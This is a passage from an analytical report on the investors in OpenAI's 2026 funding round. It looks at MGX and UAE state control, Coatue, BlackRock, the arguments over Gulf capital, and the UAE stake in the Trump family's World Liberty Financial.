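Bloomberg reported in October that the UAE group was expected to contribute up to $10 billion. The expected contribution was several billion, according to a report that 钛媒体 relayed on 6 November.

The November figure has no traceable origin. TMTPost (钛媒体) published it at 21:20 China time, attributing it only to "reports". Jiemian, another Chinese outlet, published nearly the same text sixteen minutes later with the same attribution. The Hong Kong Economic Journal then carried the same figures without naming an original outlet. Because the three publications repeat the same numbers in almost the same words, they amount to one unidentified source.

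All three gave OpenAI's original price as up to $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg had consistently reported $1.4 trillion, so the story probably did not begin with Bloomberg. The Financial Times also reported that the UAE investors would be the largest, but the dollar amount comes only from the untraced report.

It is also vague. The Chinese phrase, 数十亿美元, is the usual translation of "billions of dollars" and would fit either $2 billion or $9 billion. The October figure was a ceiling on what the funds had discussed, whereas the November figure described a commitment. Both reports would be consistent with a group that discussed investing up to $10 billion and then committed $8 billion, or only $2 billion.

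The UAE share of the round may have risen or fallen from the third that Bloomberg's figure implied. A $3 billion commitment would be 15% of the reduced target, and an $8 billion commitment would be 40%. Either amount would make the UAE the largest investor, ahead of SoftBank and Coatue, which were each discussing only several hundred million dollars, so that ranking doesn't establish its share.

Semafor reported that MGX aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year. If MGX had invested $10 billion in OpenAI without partners, it would have used up about a year's planned spending. This may be why it sought partners and why the amount came down, if it did, though the fall in AI shares in October would explain a smaller commitment just as well.

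### Who decides, and how separate they are from the government

Professional investors do much of the work at MGX. Al Idrissi came from Mubadala's investment business, and Semafor describes a New York office full of people who have worked in venture capital and private equity. According to the same article, MGX gets into sought-after deals partly because of its powerful principals, Sheikh Tahnoon and Al Mubarak.

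In September 2025 MGX's board "reviewed and endorsed" a series of large investments, including the one in OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s 2nd board meeting of 2025* (2025). At its last meeting of that year, the board approved the 2026 budget, Aletihad reported. The endorsement may have come after MGX had already paid, so it does not prove that the board must approve each deal in advance. But MGX's managers seem very unlikely to commit billions of dollars to one company without the chairman's agreement.

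The board met again on 19 October 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the talks with OpenAI. Al Bayan's account mentions OpenAI's revenue growth and IPO preparations, but not the new round. The omission is weak evidence of MGX's intentions, because these announcements generally cover deals MGX has already made.

MGX is a company with its own managers, and its main fund has outside backers. In those respects it is more independent of the government than a ministry or a reserve fund that invests only state money. But its leadership is not separate from the government. The council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy created MGX, and the government's media office announces its board meetings. Its chairman is also the country's national security adviser. If he wanted MGX to make or refuse an investment to serve the state's interests, he would not need to persuade another institution.

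That does not mean he has done so. Nothing reported about MGX's purchases of OpenAI shares requires a political explanation, since many private investors bought the same shares in the same rounds. MGX also has a reason to keep pursuing returns, because Fund I's outside investors can refuse to invest in a second fund if the first performs badly. But they cannot replace the chairman, and the unnamed UAE funds may face even less outside pressure, depending on which funds they are.

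## Coatue and BlackRock

Coatue and BlackRock are American firms that invest mainly for clients. Coatue probably paid into the first close, but its reported contribution is small for a firm that CNBC described as leading the round. The only evidence of BlackRock's involvement is of talks. Its clearer role in AI is buying data centres in partnership with MGX.

### Coatue and its clients

Philippe Laffont founded Coatue in 1999, after working as an analyst at the hedge fund Tiger Management. He still leads its investing in listed and private companies, according to Coatue. Thomas Laffont, his brother and co-founder, joined in 2003 and started the firm's investing in private companies. Investors call a firm like Coatue a crossover investor because it buys shares both before and after a company goes public.

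According to an undated BuiltWorlds profile, Coatue manages about $70 billion for individuals, nonprofits and institutions. Much of its money is in the stock market. Agent402's *SEC Form 13F-HR*, a copy of Coatue's regulatory filing for the end of June 2026, shows one holding of about $3 billion making up 6.3% of the total, which implies roughly $48 billion of US-listed shares. The filing excludes stakes in private companies such as OpenAI.

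Coatue invests through many separate funds. A notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator, names 13 of them in an application to invest together in the same companies. A single Coatue investment in OpenAI could therefore come from several funds with different clients.

The fund with the most public information is the Coatue Innovative Strategies Fund, or CTEK, which opened in May 2025. Individuals who meet the legal wealth tests can join with $50,000, and the fund had $6.6 billion by the end of April 2026, according to Coatue's *CTEK One Year Anniversary*. The family offices of Jeff Bezos and Michael Dell committed the first $1 billion. Laffont and Coatue's employees planned to add at least $150 million, according to Coatue's launch announcement, *Expanding Access to Innovation*.

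CTEK's investors cannot all withdraw at once, because the fund expects to buy back no more than 5% of its net assets each quarter and its board can postpone or suspend those purchases. The limit lets CTEK hold shares that it cannot sell quickly. Its investors still expect a financial return, though, and have no reason to accept a lower one to support a government's policy.

### Its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

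Coatue took part in OpenAI's August 2025 fundraising. Fortune (2025) cites a New York Times report that investors asked for five times the amount on offer, and that some early backers resented getting less than they wanted. Sixteen months later, an adviser described "arm twisting" to get existing investors to buy. Coatue also joined the March 2026 round but did not co-lead it. Neither round's account gives the amount Coatue invested.

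Coatue seems to have played a more prominent role at Anthropic. Ithildin's *Philippe Laffont*, an anonymous online profile, says Coatue first invested there in September 2025 and co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026. F4's *Coatue*, which tracks the firm's deals, also lists it as a co-lead of that round. Both sources are weak, but they agree, and Coatue's own figures confirm that it has a large stake in Anthropic. MGX also co-led the round, so the two investors had worked together on a large AI deal before the autumn.

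At the end of March 2026, OpenAI was CTEK's largest holding, at about 10% of the fund. Coatue's *Consolidated Schedule of Investments* has two inconsistent lists for that date, with Anthropic at 10% in one and 5.6% in the other, but OpenAI is first in both. As of 31 October, Coatue put Anthropic at 11.8% of the fund's net assets and OpenAI at 6%.

OpenAI's percentage of the fund could have fallen without CTEK selling any shares. New clients were putting in large sums, about $963 million net at the start of November alone, and new cash reduces every existing holding as a percentage of the fund. Anthropic's percentage held up because its value rose faster, CTEK bought more of it, or both. When the fund went into the autumn round, its stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was worth nearly twice its stake in OpenAI.

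Coatue has also moved into infrastructure through a venture called Next Frontier, which buys land with access to power for data centres, according to headlines collected in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Coatue News & Updates*. Next Frontier's first project is a 430-megawatt campus in Indiana with the cloud company Fluidstack, and Anthropic is among the intended users of its sites. Like MGX, Coatue owns parts of competing AI developers and invests in the facilities they need, though no government directs it.

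### How a co-lead can supply a small share

On 22 October CNBC reported that Coatue and the UAE investors were leading the round, while Bloomberg reported that Coatue was only in talks to co-lead it. Two weeks later, TMTPost relayed a report that Coatue was discussing an investment of several hundred million dollars. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI had already used "co-lead" loosely in March.

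OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from three technology companies in February, and individuals contributed more than $3 billion of the $122 billion round. That left less than $9 billion for all the other funds, including the five co-leads other than SoftBank. Even if those five had supplied all of it, they would have averaged under $1.8 billion each, or less than 1.5% of the round.

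Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reports that, a week before the round closed, the five firms were co-leading a portion of about $10 billion from financial investors. OpenAI then listed them with SoftBank as co-leads of the whole round.

Coatue could have had a similar position in the autumn, leading a group of venture and technology investors while the UAE funds supplied most of the money, but no outlet has reported that OpenAI divided the round this way. A $500 million investment would be 2.5% of a $20 billion round, a larger share than the average March co-lead could have had.

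The title of lead investor was a stronger signal in August 2025. The investment firm Dragoneer led OpenAI's fundraising that month with $2.8 billion, and OpenAI came to represent roughly 10% of its funds, according to Fortune. Other investors could infer that Dragoneer had studied the company closely, because a mistake would have been very costly. Several hundred million dollars from Coatue would be around 1% of the $70 billion it was once said to manage, so others can infer much less about how confident it is in the price.

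Coatue may instead have planned to invest more and then changed its mind. Some investors did so during October's fall in AI shares, though Dina does not name them. By 30 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was 7.8% below its record of 6 October, a fall that would have affected Coatue because it holds tens of billions of dollars in listed shares.

However, little in CTEK's figures suggests that Coatue ran short of money. The fund gained between 0.3% and 0.4% in October, and the new cash that arrived at the start of November would alone have covered an investment of several hundred million dollars. CTEK can put up to about half of its assets into private companies, and the seven private companies among its ten largest holdings came to 39%, so it probably had some room left, depending on its smaller private holdings. OpenAI was short of buyers and had little reason to turn Coatue away,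 so if Coatue settled on a small amount, it probably did so by choice.

The figure may also be wrong or incomplete. TMTPost's report, which has no traceable origin, described Coatue as still in talks on 6 November. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026) says Bloomberg's sources placed Coatue in the first close that same day. TMTPost's report may already have been out of date when it appeared, or Coatue may have paid once and been discussing a second investment. In the second case, several hundred million dollars would understate its total.

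Coatue's existing stake complicates its value as a lead investor, whatever the amount. Like a new investor, an existing shareholder wants to buy at a low price, but a high price lets it report a higher value for the shares it already owns. Coatue values its private holdings itself, and a new funding round is an obvious reference point. The smaller its new purchase relative to its old stake, the more it gains from a high price. This does not show that Coatue supported a high price, and OpenAI's valuation fell before the round closed.

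The public still does not know how much Coatue paid, which of its funds invested, or whether it negotiated the reduction to $1.25 trillion. CTEK must publish its holdings, so any stake it bought should eventually appear in its filings, but Coatue's other private funds do not have to publish theirs.

### BlackRock's money and its clients' money

BlackRock, based in New York, is the world's largest asset manager, with more than $13 trillion under management in the autumn of 2025. Nearly all of that belongs to clients. Much of it is in index funds, which hold the shares in a published list such as the S&P 500 and so cannot choose to buy shares in a private company like OpenAI. Managers choose the investments in some of BlackRock's other funds, and those funds' rules may allow private shares.

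BlackRock also has its own money, which belongs to its shareholders and is tiny compared with what it manages for clients. It uses this money to run the business, start new funds and buy other firms.

A third part of the business invests in infrastructure. BlackRock greatly enlarged it in October 2024 by buying Global Infrastructure Partners, which raises long-term funds from large institutions to buy assets such as airports, pipelines and data centres. The money in these funds is also mostly from clients, who invested it to buy physical assets that produce steady income, so shares in a loss-making AI developer would be an odd purchase for these funds.

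BlackRock's first documented direct investment in OpenAI came through affiliated funds in the March 2026 round. OpenAI did not disclose the amount. Fortune's list of investors in the August 2025 fundraising includes Blackstone, a separate company, but not BlackRock. The list may be incomplete, so BlackRock may have held a stake earlier. Many BlackRock clients also have an indirect interest in OpenAI through index funds that own shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

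### The AI Infrastructure Partnership and Aligned Data Centers

BlackRock and MGX were already business partners when Bloomberg reported that they might invest in OpenAI together. In September 2024 they joined Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners in a venture to buy and build data centres and the power supply for them. The chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI joined in 2025, and the venture took the name AI Infrastructure Partnership. The Kuwait Investment Authority, another Gulf sovereign investor, and Singapore's Temasek also agreed to invest.

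The founders aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and borrow enough to bring the total to as much as $100 billion. Lenders will often finance a large part of a data centre because a tenant with a long lease pays predictable rent. Stanciuc calls the partnership a "$30B infrastructure vehicle", but the $30 billion was a fundraising goal, and the amount the partners have raised or spent may differ.

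Their first big purchase was Aligned Data Centers. In October 2025 the partnership, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners agreed to buy the whole company from funds run by Macquarie Asset Management and other investors. The price of about $40 billion was an enterprise value, which includes debt, so the buyers did not need that much cash. Aligned had about 50 campuses in North and South America, with more than five gigawatts of capacity running or planned.

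At signing, the buyers expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2026, once regulators had approved it. That timetable is not evidence that the sale has closed. MGX, an Abu Dhabi company, was due to become Aligned's largest shareholder, with BlackRock's infrastructure clients holding a smaller stake.

Owning Aligned would give BlackRock and MGX an interest in OpenAI's ability to pay for compute, but no stake in OpenAI itself. Data centres are worth more when AI developers have money to rent them. The interest is general, because other AI developers and cloud companies also rent data centres.

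Stanciuc concludes from the partnership that the pairing of MGX and BlackRock in the OpenAI talks "is not a coincidence". The partnership may well have made a joint investment easier to arrange, because the two firms already knew how to divide costs and decisions. But both had invested in OpenAI in March, along with more than 20 other institutions, and a company seeking money would approach its existing shareholders anyway.

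### BlackRock's talks with OpenAI

The reporting on BlackRock's possible role in the autumn round comes from Bloomberg's story of 5 October. According to 金融界's summary, BlackRock was discussing whether to take part and might invest with the UAE consortium. The $10 billion limit in the same story applied to the UAE funds, and nobody has said how much BlackRock might invest.

Some retellings made BlackRock's role sound larger. Stanciuc's article opens with OpenAI asking the UAE funds and BlackRock for $30 billion, as if the two would fill the round between them. The article later puts the UAE funds' share at $10 billion at most and mentions three other possible investors. If the UAE funds and BlackRock were filling the round alone, BlackRock would have to provide the other $20 billion, which no source has suggested.

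On 25 October, Dina mentioned BlackRock's talks with OpenAI, but only repeated Bloomberg's earlier report. Later lists of investors omit BlackRock. No outlet has reported that it invested or that it refused.

BlackRock may be missing from those lists because it objected to the price, or it may still be deciding, since OpenAI has extended the deadline. Reporters may also have missed a small purchase by one or two of its funds, because they listed the best-known investors and BlackRock's clients were among the less prominent ones in March. OpenAI published a long list of participants when it closed the March round, and a similar list for this round would show whether BlackRock took part.

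## The view that Gulf money benefits OpenAI, the United States and the UAE

OpenAI's executives, American officials and Emirati officials have all publicly defended Gulf investment in AI. Most were speaking about the wider relationship rather than the autumn round, but their reasons apply to both. In their account, OpenAI gets money that few others could supply, the United States gets help paying for its AI industry while keeping a rich partner away from China, and the UAE gets a stake in an industry that does not depend on oil.

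### Why OpenAI wants investors this large

OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, said in *The Long View*, an interview published by the OpenAI investor T. Rowe Price, that she did not think any one company, "any one country even", could do what OpenAI is doing. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* quotes her as saying in mid-2026 that the largest IPO until then had raised about $30 billion. OpenAI originally wanted to raise the same amount from private investors in the autumn.

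Few private investors can supply much of such a sum. The UAE funds at first discussed investing up to $10 billion, nearly as much as the $12 billion that all the investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together promised in March. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to OpenAI. SoftBank borrowed to invest, and Abu Dhabi has less need to borrow. UAE Preferred's *UAE’s $1.4T US Investment Accelerating, Says Ambassador Al Otaiba*, on a website run by the UAE's embassy in Washington, puts the country's sovereign funds at more than $2 trillion, so $10 billion would be less than 0.5% of that.

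Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reluctantly reached the same conclusion. In a memo leaked in July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital. Kurko (2025) reported in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that Amodei acknowledged the ethical problems but thought Anthropic needed the money to stay competitive. His judgment is better evidence than OpenAI's own because he had no wish to flatter Gulf investors.

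Supporters also say that Gulf investors are patient. UAE Preferred describes economic ties with the United States as a story "written in decades". The war with Iran tested that claim. By 17 March 2026, Iran had launched nearly 2,000 missiles and drones at the UAE, according to a letter from the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, published by UAE Preferred (2026). MGX still co-led the OpenAI round that closed two weeks later. In October, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reported that Gulf sovereign funds were heading for one of their busiest years ever.

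But OpenAI may not need its autumn investors to be very patient. If it lists in the first half of 2027 as planned, they could sell their shares on the public market within months, subject to any restrictions. Patience would matter more if the listing slipped again or the shares fell afterwards, and MGX's outside backers might then be less patient than a state.

The financial argument also depends on the investor staying passive. A fund that supplies billions is less useful to OpenAI if it wants a say in where OpenAI builds or whom it serves. MGX's public reasons for investing are commercial. After the March round, its board cited "deep conviction" in OpenAI's growth and long-term role, according to Sharjah 24. But what MGX could demand depends on its rights as a shareholder, whatever its stated reasons.

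### The American argument about China

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the American argument bluntly in May 2025, the week after Trump toured the Gulf. He said he wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI" and not for Chinese infrastructure, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He argued that rejecting them would "drive them into the arms of China", which would gladly sell them chips. Altman publicly backed Sacks and called the critics naive, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Hails Trump's AI Strategy In Middle East As Power Move*.

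At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he would judge who wins the AI race by whether the world is using American or Chinese technology in five years (Combs, 2026, *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*). He pointed to the 1990s, when partnerships helped Microsoft and Intel dominate desktop computing. On this view, a Gulf state that pays for data centres full of American chips helps as both a customer and a source of capital. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes similar American aims: replacing Chinese technology in the Gulf, opening markets for American chips and cloud services, and securing Gulf capital for US-led AI development.

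The two governments wrote part of this into an agreement in May 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a similar arrangement, with a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and UAE investment in Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre programme.

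Sacks's warning about China applies better to chips than to shares. Abu Dhabi might well buy Chinese chips if Washington refused to sell it American ones, whereas MGX could buy more of Anthropic if OpenAI refused its money. The shares help the United States less directly, by giving an investor with billions in American AI developers a reason to want them to beat their Chinese rivals.

This argument assumes that the UAE will stay aligned with Washington. The National (2026) quoted Al Otaiba in May as saying that the UAE is "all in on American tech, we are not hedging". AGBI (2025) reported that Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a London think tank, saw the UAE's investment pledge as a choice of the United States over China, Russia and India.

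Belbagi (2026) reports in *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?* that Gulf sovereign funds invested a record $53.9 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026. Nearly half went to the United States, but China was the second-largest destination. Gulf investors as a group have therefore not stopped investing in China, though these totals cover all Gulf funds and many industries, so they do not show that the UAE is backing Chinese AI. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that China has been pressing hard to strengthen its technological influence in the region.

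Alignment also depends on US policy. Sacks himself accused the Biden administration of alienating the Gulf states by keeping them out of AI. A later president could change that policy again, and the UAE would still own its OpenAI shares.

### What the UAE wants from AI

The UAE's official aim goes beyond earning investment returns. When President Mohamed bin Zayed met Altman in September 2025, his office said that cooperation with OpenAI fitted the country's ambition to build an "integrated AI ecosystem" and a knowledge-based economy. *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025) also lists global leadership in AI as a goal.

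Officials connect this ambition to energy. Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister and head of the state oil company ADNOC, called AI supremacy "essentially an energy play", as UAE Preferred reported. Data centres need a lot of power, and the UAE has energy to sell. Al Jaber also wants AI to make existing industry more efficient. In January 2026 he described it as the operating system of the country's industrial strategy, meant to improve "every barrel, every megawatt and every production line", according to the Jamaica Stock Exchange's *ADSW 2026 Opens With Call for Energy Security, AI Infrastructure* (2026).

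Stanciuc reported that Altman made a matching pitch in Abu Dhabi in early November, saying that AI would "transform the economics of the energy world". According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, the UAE was investing heavily in AI and hoped to use OpenAI's technology to improve its energy production.

More efficient oil production is useful, but it does not diversify the economy away from oil. OpenAI shares provide some diversification, at least financially, because their value does not depend directly on the oil price. They also add to MGX's already large bet on AI, and its stakes in AI developers and data centres could all lose value together if spending on AI fell. The risk to Abu Dhabi as a whole is modest because its sovereign funds own so much else.

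Supporters also cite access to technology as a benefit. Building frontier AI from scratch would cost the UAE far more than a minority stake and might not succeed. But owning shares does not give the UAE the right to use models or receive chips. It gets those through separate contracts and export approvals, which the investment may make easier to negotiate.

The Emirati argument therefore depends partly on price. The $1.25 trillion valuation is about 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion. MGX's $20 billion paper gain on Anthropic shows that buying expensive AI shares can pay off, but other investors' reluctance suggests that many doubt it will this time. Abu Dhabi might accept a lower return in exchange for better access to technology, but a foreign pension fund invested in MGX's fund would get the same lower return without the access.

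### How much of the $1.4 trillion pledge the UAE has carried out

Supporters cite the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years more often than any other commitment. It followed a March 2025 White House meeting between Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon, MGX's chairman. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) lists AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing as the main areas. Deals under the commitment included the data centre partnership between MGX and BlackRock, and a $25 billion energy and data centre venture involving the Abu Dhabi fund ADQ.

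The pledge averages $140 billion a year, which Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, put at more than a quarter of the UAE's annual national income. MEES, an energy newsletter, predicted in March 2025 that investment on this scale would probably never happen, though it expected the UAE to invest heavily.

Emirati officials say they are ahead of schedule. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, vice-chair of MGX and a senior government official, said in June 2026 that the UAE was "exceeding commitments" from a year earlier, according to UAE Preferred. In a letter of 19 October 2026, Al Otaiba put the UAE's spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Meeting the pledge at an even pace from March 2025 would have required about $220 billion by then, so his claim could be consistent with it. But EconoTimes notes that Al Otaiba did not disclose the targets and that the figures in his letter did not show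 how he reached the total.

The most detailed public list supports a smaller number. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* counts more than $100 billion of "investments, purchases, and deals" announced in the year after Trump's visit in May 2025. The council promotes trade between the two countries and has no reason to understate the total. Its list includes three orders for Boeing aircraft worth a total of $65.5 billion, which are purchases rather than investments, and $60 billion of oil and gas production inside the UAE. Those items alone exceed $100 billion, so the council must have left some of them out of its total or stated a total well below the list's value. The list includes MGX's investment in OpenAI but gives no amount.

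Belbagi's figures allow a rough check of the official claims. If nearly half of $53.9 billion went to the United States, all the Gulf's sovereign funds together invested less than $27 billion there in six months. The UAE alone would have needed to invest $70 billion in that time to keep an even pace. The comparison probably misses investments by state companies such as ADNOC and routine purchases of listed shares, and the UAE may have planned to invest more in later years. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the claims are hard to accept without an itemised account.

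Another official figure covers the UAE's total investment in the United States, which Semafor reported was already more than $1 trillion when the UAE made the pledge. The embassy cited the same threshold in February 2026, and Emirati representatives cited it at a New York forum in November, according to *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That total built up over decades, so it doesn't show how much the UAE has added since 2025.

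The UAE has therefore carried out part of its pledge, but the amount is unmeasured. OpenAI's round would add little, since even the full $10 billion first discussed would be 0.7% of the pledge.

### Whether the UAE would have invested anyway

*Three Explanations for the Foreign Investment Pledges* (2025) raises the possibility that governments making such pledges are mostly packaging investments that they or their companies had already planned. The UAE's pledge fits this description well. Reuters' *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* (2025) found that only one of the listed deals, an aluminium smelter, appeared fully new, and the company behind it said it had wanted to build one for several years.

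TBPN Digest (2025) summarises an argument by Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, that the matching rule brings in new capital because each megawatt that a Gulf country builds at home requires another in the United States. The rule is a better test than a headline total, but it also allows the UAE to "invest in" data centres, so the UAE could perhaps meet the requirement with projects it would have financed anyway. Aligned Data Centers, for example, was already operating when MGX and its partners agreed to buy it, so the purchase adds computing capacity only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have.

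The objection hardly matters to the argument that Gulf money benefits OpenAI, because new money pays for compute whether MGX decided to invest last month or three years ago. It also hardly matters to the argument that the UAE benefits, which depends on what the UAE gets for its money.

The objection weakens the American argument more. MGX would probably have bought OpenAI shares without a pledge, as private investors did. If so, Washington cannot count the whole investment as a result of its diplomacy, or as a fair return for whatever it gave the UAE.

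A pledge can still make planned investments more likely to go ahead, because once a government has promised them publicly, cancelling them would damage it politically. The Business Council counted ten new commercial agreements in the first months of 2026, most of them in March and April, when the UAE could easily have used the war as an excuse to delay.

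## The view that Gulf money gives a foreign government leverage

Supporters of Gulf investment point out that few other investors could supply such large sums. Critics see a danger in the same fact, because a company with few alternatives may find it hard to refuse what its investors want. Their argument has four premises:

1. The funds answer to a government that nobody elected.
2. A company that needs money repeatedly will avoid offending the investors who supply it.
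3. An investor can have influence without votes or a board seat.
4. A government with that influence could use frontier AI for surveillance or repression.

Members of Congress, journalists and the head of Anthropic have each made parts of this case, mostly about Anthropic or the Trump family's business rather than OpenAI's autumn round. There is evidence about who controls the funds and how Emirati officials have used money and technology in the past, but the claims about how an investor would influence OpenAI are predictions.

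### Who the funds answer to

The rulers of the seven emirates choose the UAE's president, whose brother, Sheikh Tahnoon, chairs MGX. The only national body with elected members is an advisory council. Elected governments can also misuse state funds, but Emiratis, unlike voters in those countries, cannot vote their government out.

MGX's professional managers and profit-seeking backers make political instructions less likely, but state control of the fund is documented. The public record of MGX's investments in OpenAI doesn't show that Abu Dhabi has ever used that control to press an AI company.

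### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic faced the same choice a year before OpenAI. In a Slack message obtained by WIRED, Dario Amodei told employees that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025.

Amodei conceded that the investment would enrich "dictators". He called this "a real downside", but thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success". He wrote that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without Gulf capital, and The American Bazaar quotes him as adding that he really wished the company "weren't in this position".

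The message reversed Anthropic's earlier position. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI's arrival, partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. Anthropic had also turned down Saudi money. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the change as a sign that even companies known for their ethics abandon those ethics when they need to pay for infrastructure.

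Amodei did set a limit, which was that Anthropic would accept a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", according to The American Bazaar. This seems to mean that a Gulf fund could share in Anthropic's profits without bargaining for anything else. But the limit covers only what an investor gets for its money. An investor with no special rights can still decline to invest next time, and Amodei had just explained how much Anthropic needed the money.

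MGX bought Anthropic shares three times in 2026, and its $20 billion paper gain matched Amodei's prediction about who would get richer. Public accounts of these deals mention MGX receiving only shares, which is consistent with Amodei's limit, although the contracts are private.

Amodei also kept warning about authoritarian governments. In January 2026 he published an essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". MGX co-led an Anthropic funding round the following month, so the essay evidently didn't deter the fund. However, the passage Axios quotes is about China, so it was unlikely to offend Abu Dhabi.

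OpenAI's autumn deal might not have met Amodei's standard, because the reported option to lease computing capacity in the region would make the UAE a supplier as well as an investor.

### Whether OpenAI would avoid offending its investors

An investor normally cannot take back money it has already paid, so its leverage comes from being able to withhold the next payment. OpenAI was still short of its fundraising target in early December. It might drop a plan it expected Abu Dhabi to dislike even if no one there objected, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

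MGX also depends on OpenAI. Leaving OpenAI short of cash would damage MGX's own holding, which makes a threat to do so less believable. An IPO would also let OpenAI raise money from the public, so the critics' prediction is weaker if OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 as planned, and stronger if the listing is delayed again.

Amodei's memo is the critics' best evidence, because it shows a frontier AI company relaxing a principle when it needed capital. But the principle was Anthropic's own rule about whose money to take, and nobody has reported that a Gulf investor asked it to change a product or a public position. The claim that OpenAI would give in to such a request is still a prediction, though a plausible one for a company short of buyers.

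### UAE money in the Trump family's crypto company

Most of the congressional criticism concerns Emirati influence over the US government, which decides whether American chips can go to the UAE. That criticism centres on World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded in 2024. Its co-founders include President Trump's three sons and two sons of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

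On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon had signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Eric Trump had signed for the family. A World Liberty spokesperson confirmed the deal to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*. The price valued the company at just over $1 billion, when its only product was a cryptocurrency.

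The buyer, Aryam Investment 1, agreed to pay half the money up front. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, at least $187 million of that went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family. Bruggeman and Brennan (2026), in *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*, put the Trump family's part at "as much as" $187 million. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, later said Trump had made $263 million from the deal, a figure that may include later payments.

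The investors also gained a role in running World Liberty. Senate Banking Democrats report that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined the board after the investment. Both men attended MGX's board meeting in October 2026, when OpenAI was seeking money from MGX.

MGX then did business with World Liberty itself. In March 2025 World Liberty launched USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token meant to keep a value of one dollar. On 1 May its officials announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin's issuer holds a dollar in reserve for each token and can keep the interest. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family could claim about $30 million.

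The critics' case depends heavily on the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay for its Binance stake in USD1 |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdraws Biden-era limits on chip exports, and the State Department approves a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE |
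| 14 May 2025 | News emerges of a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import about 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises the export of 35,000 Nvidia chips to G42 |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the World Liberty stake |
| July 2026 | The Commerce Department eases controls on chip sales to the UAE |
| August 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports that Tahnoon and co-investors also own 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank |

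In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Warren said of the July decision that the department was giving G42 chips without a licence and "promising favorable treatment for MGX". The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) summarises the August report, which came a few weeks after a federal regulator gave the bank preliminary approval.

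Democrats have asked several authorities to investigate. House Oversight Democrats (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department's inspector general in February about the chip approval. Ro Khanna wrote to the federal prosecutor in Delaware about the stake, in a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, Warren and Andy Kim questioned the Treasury secretary about a security review of the investment. House Resolution 1186, introduced in Congress, calls the payments a foreign emolument, a benefit from a foreign state that the Constitution bars officials from accepting without Congress's consent.

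In June, five senior Senate Democrats wrote in a letter that the UAE's investment "appears to be paying off" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked Republican committee chairs to hold hearings to find out whether it had influenced the administration.

### The replies, and how well they hold up

The White House and World Liberty deny any exchange of favours. White House counsel David Warrington said Trump "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities". A spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said Trump's assets were in a trust his children managed and that there were no conflicts of interest.

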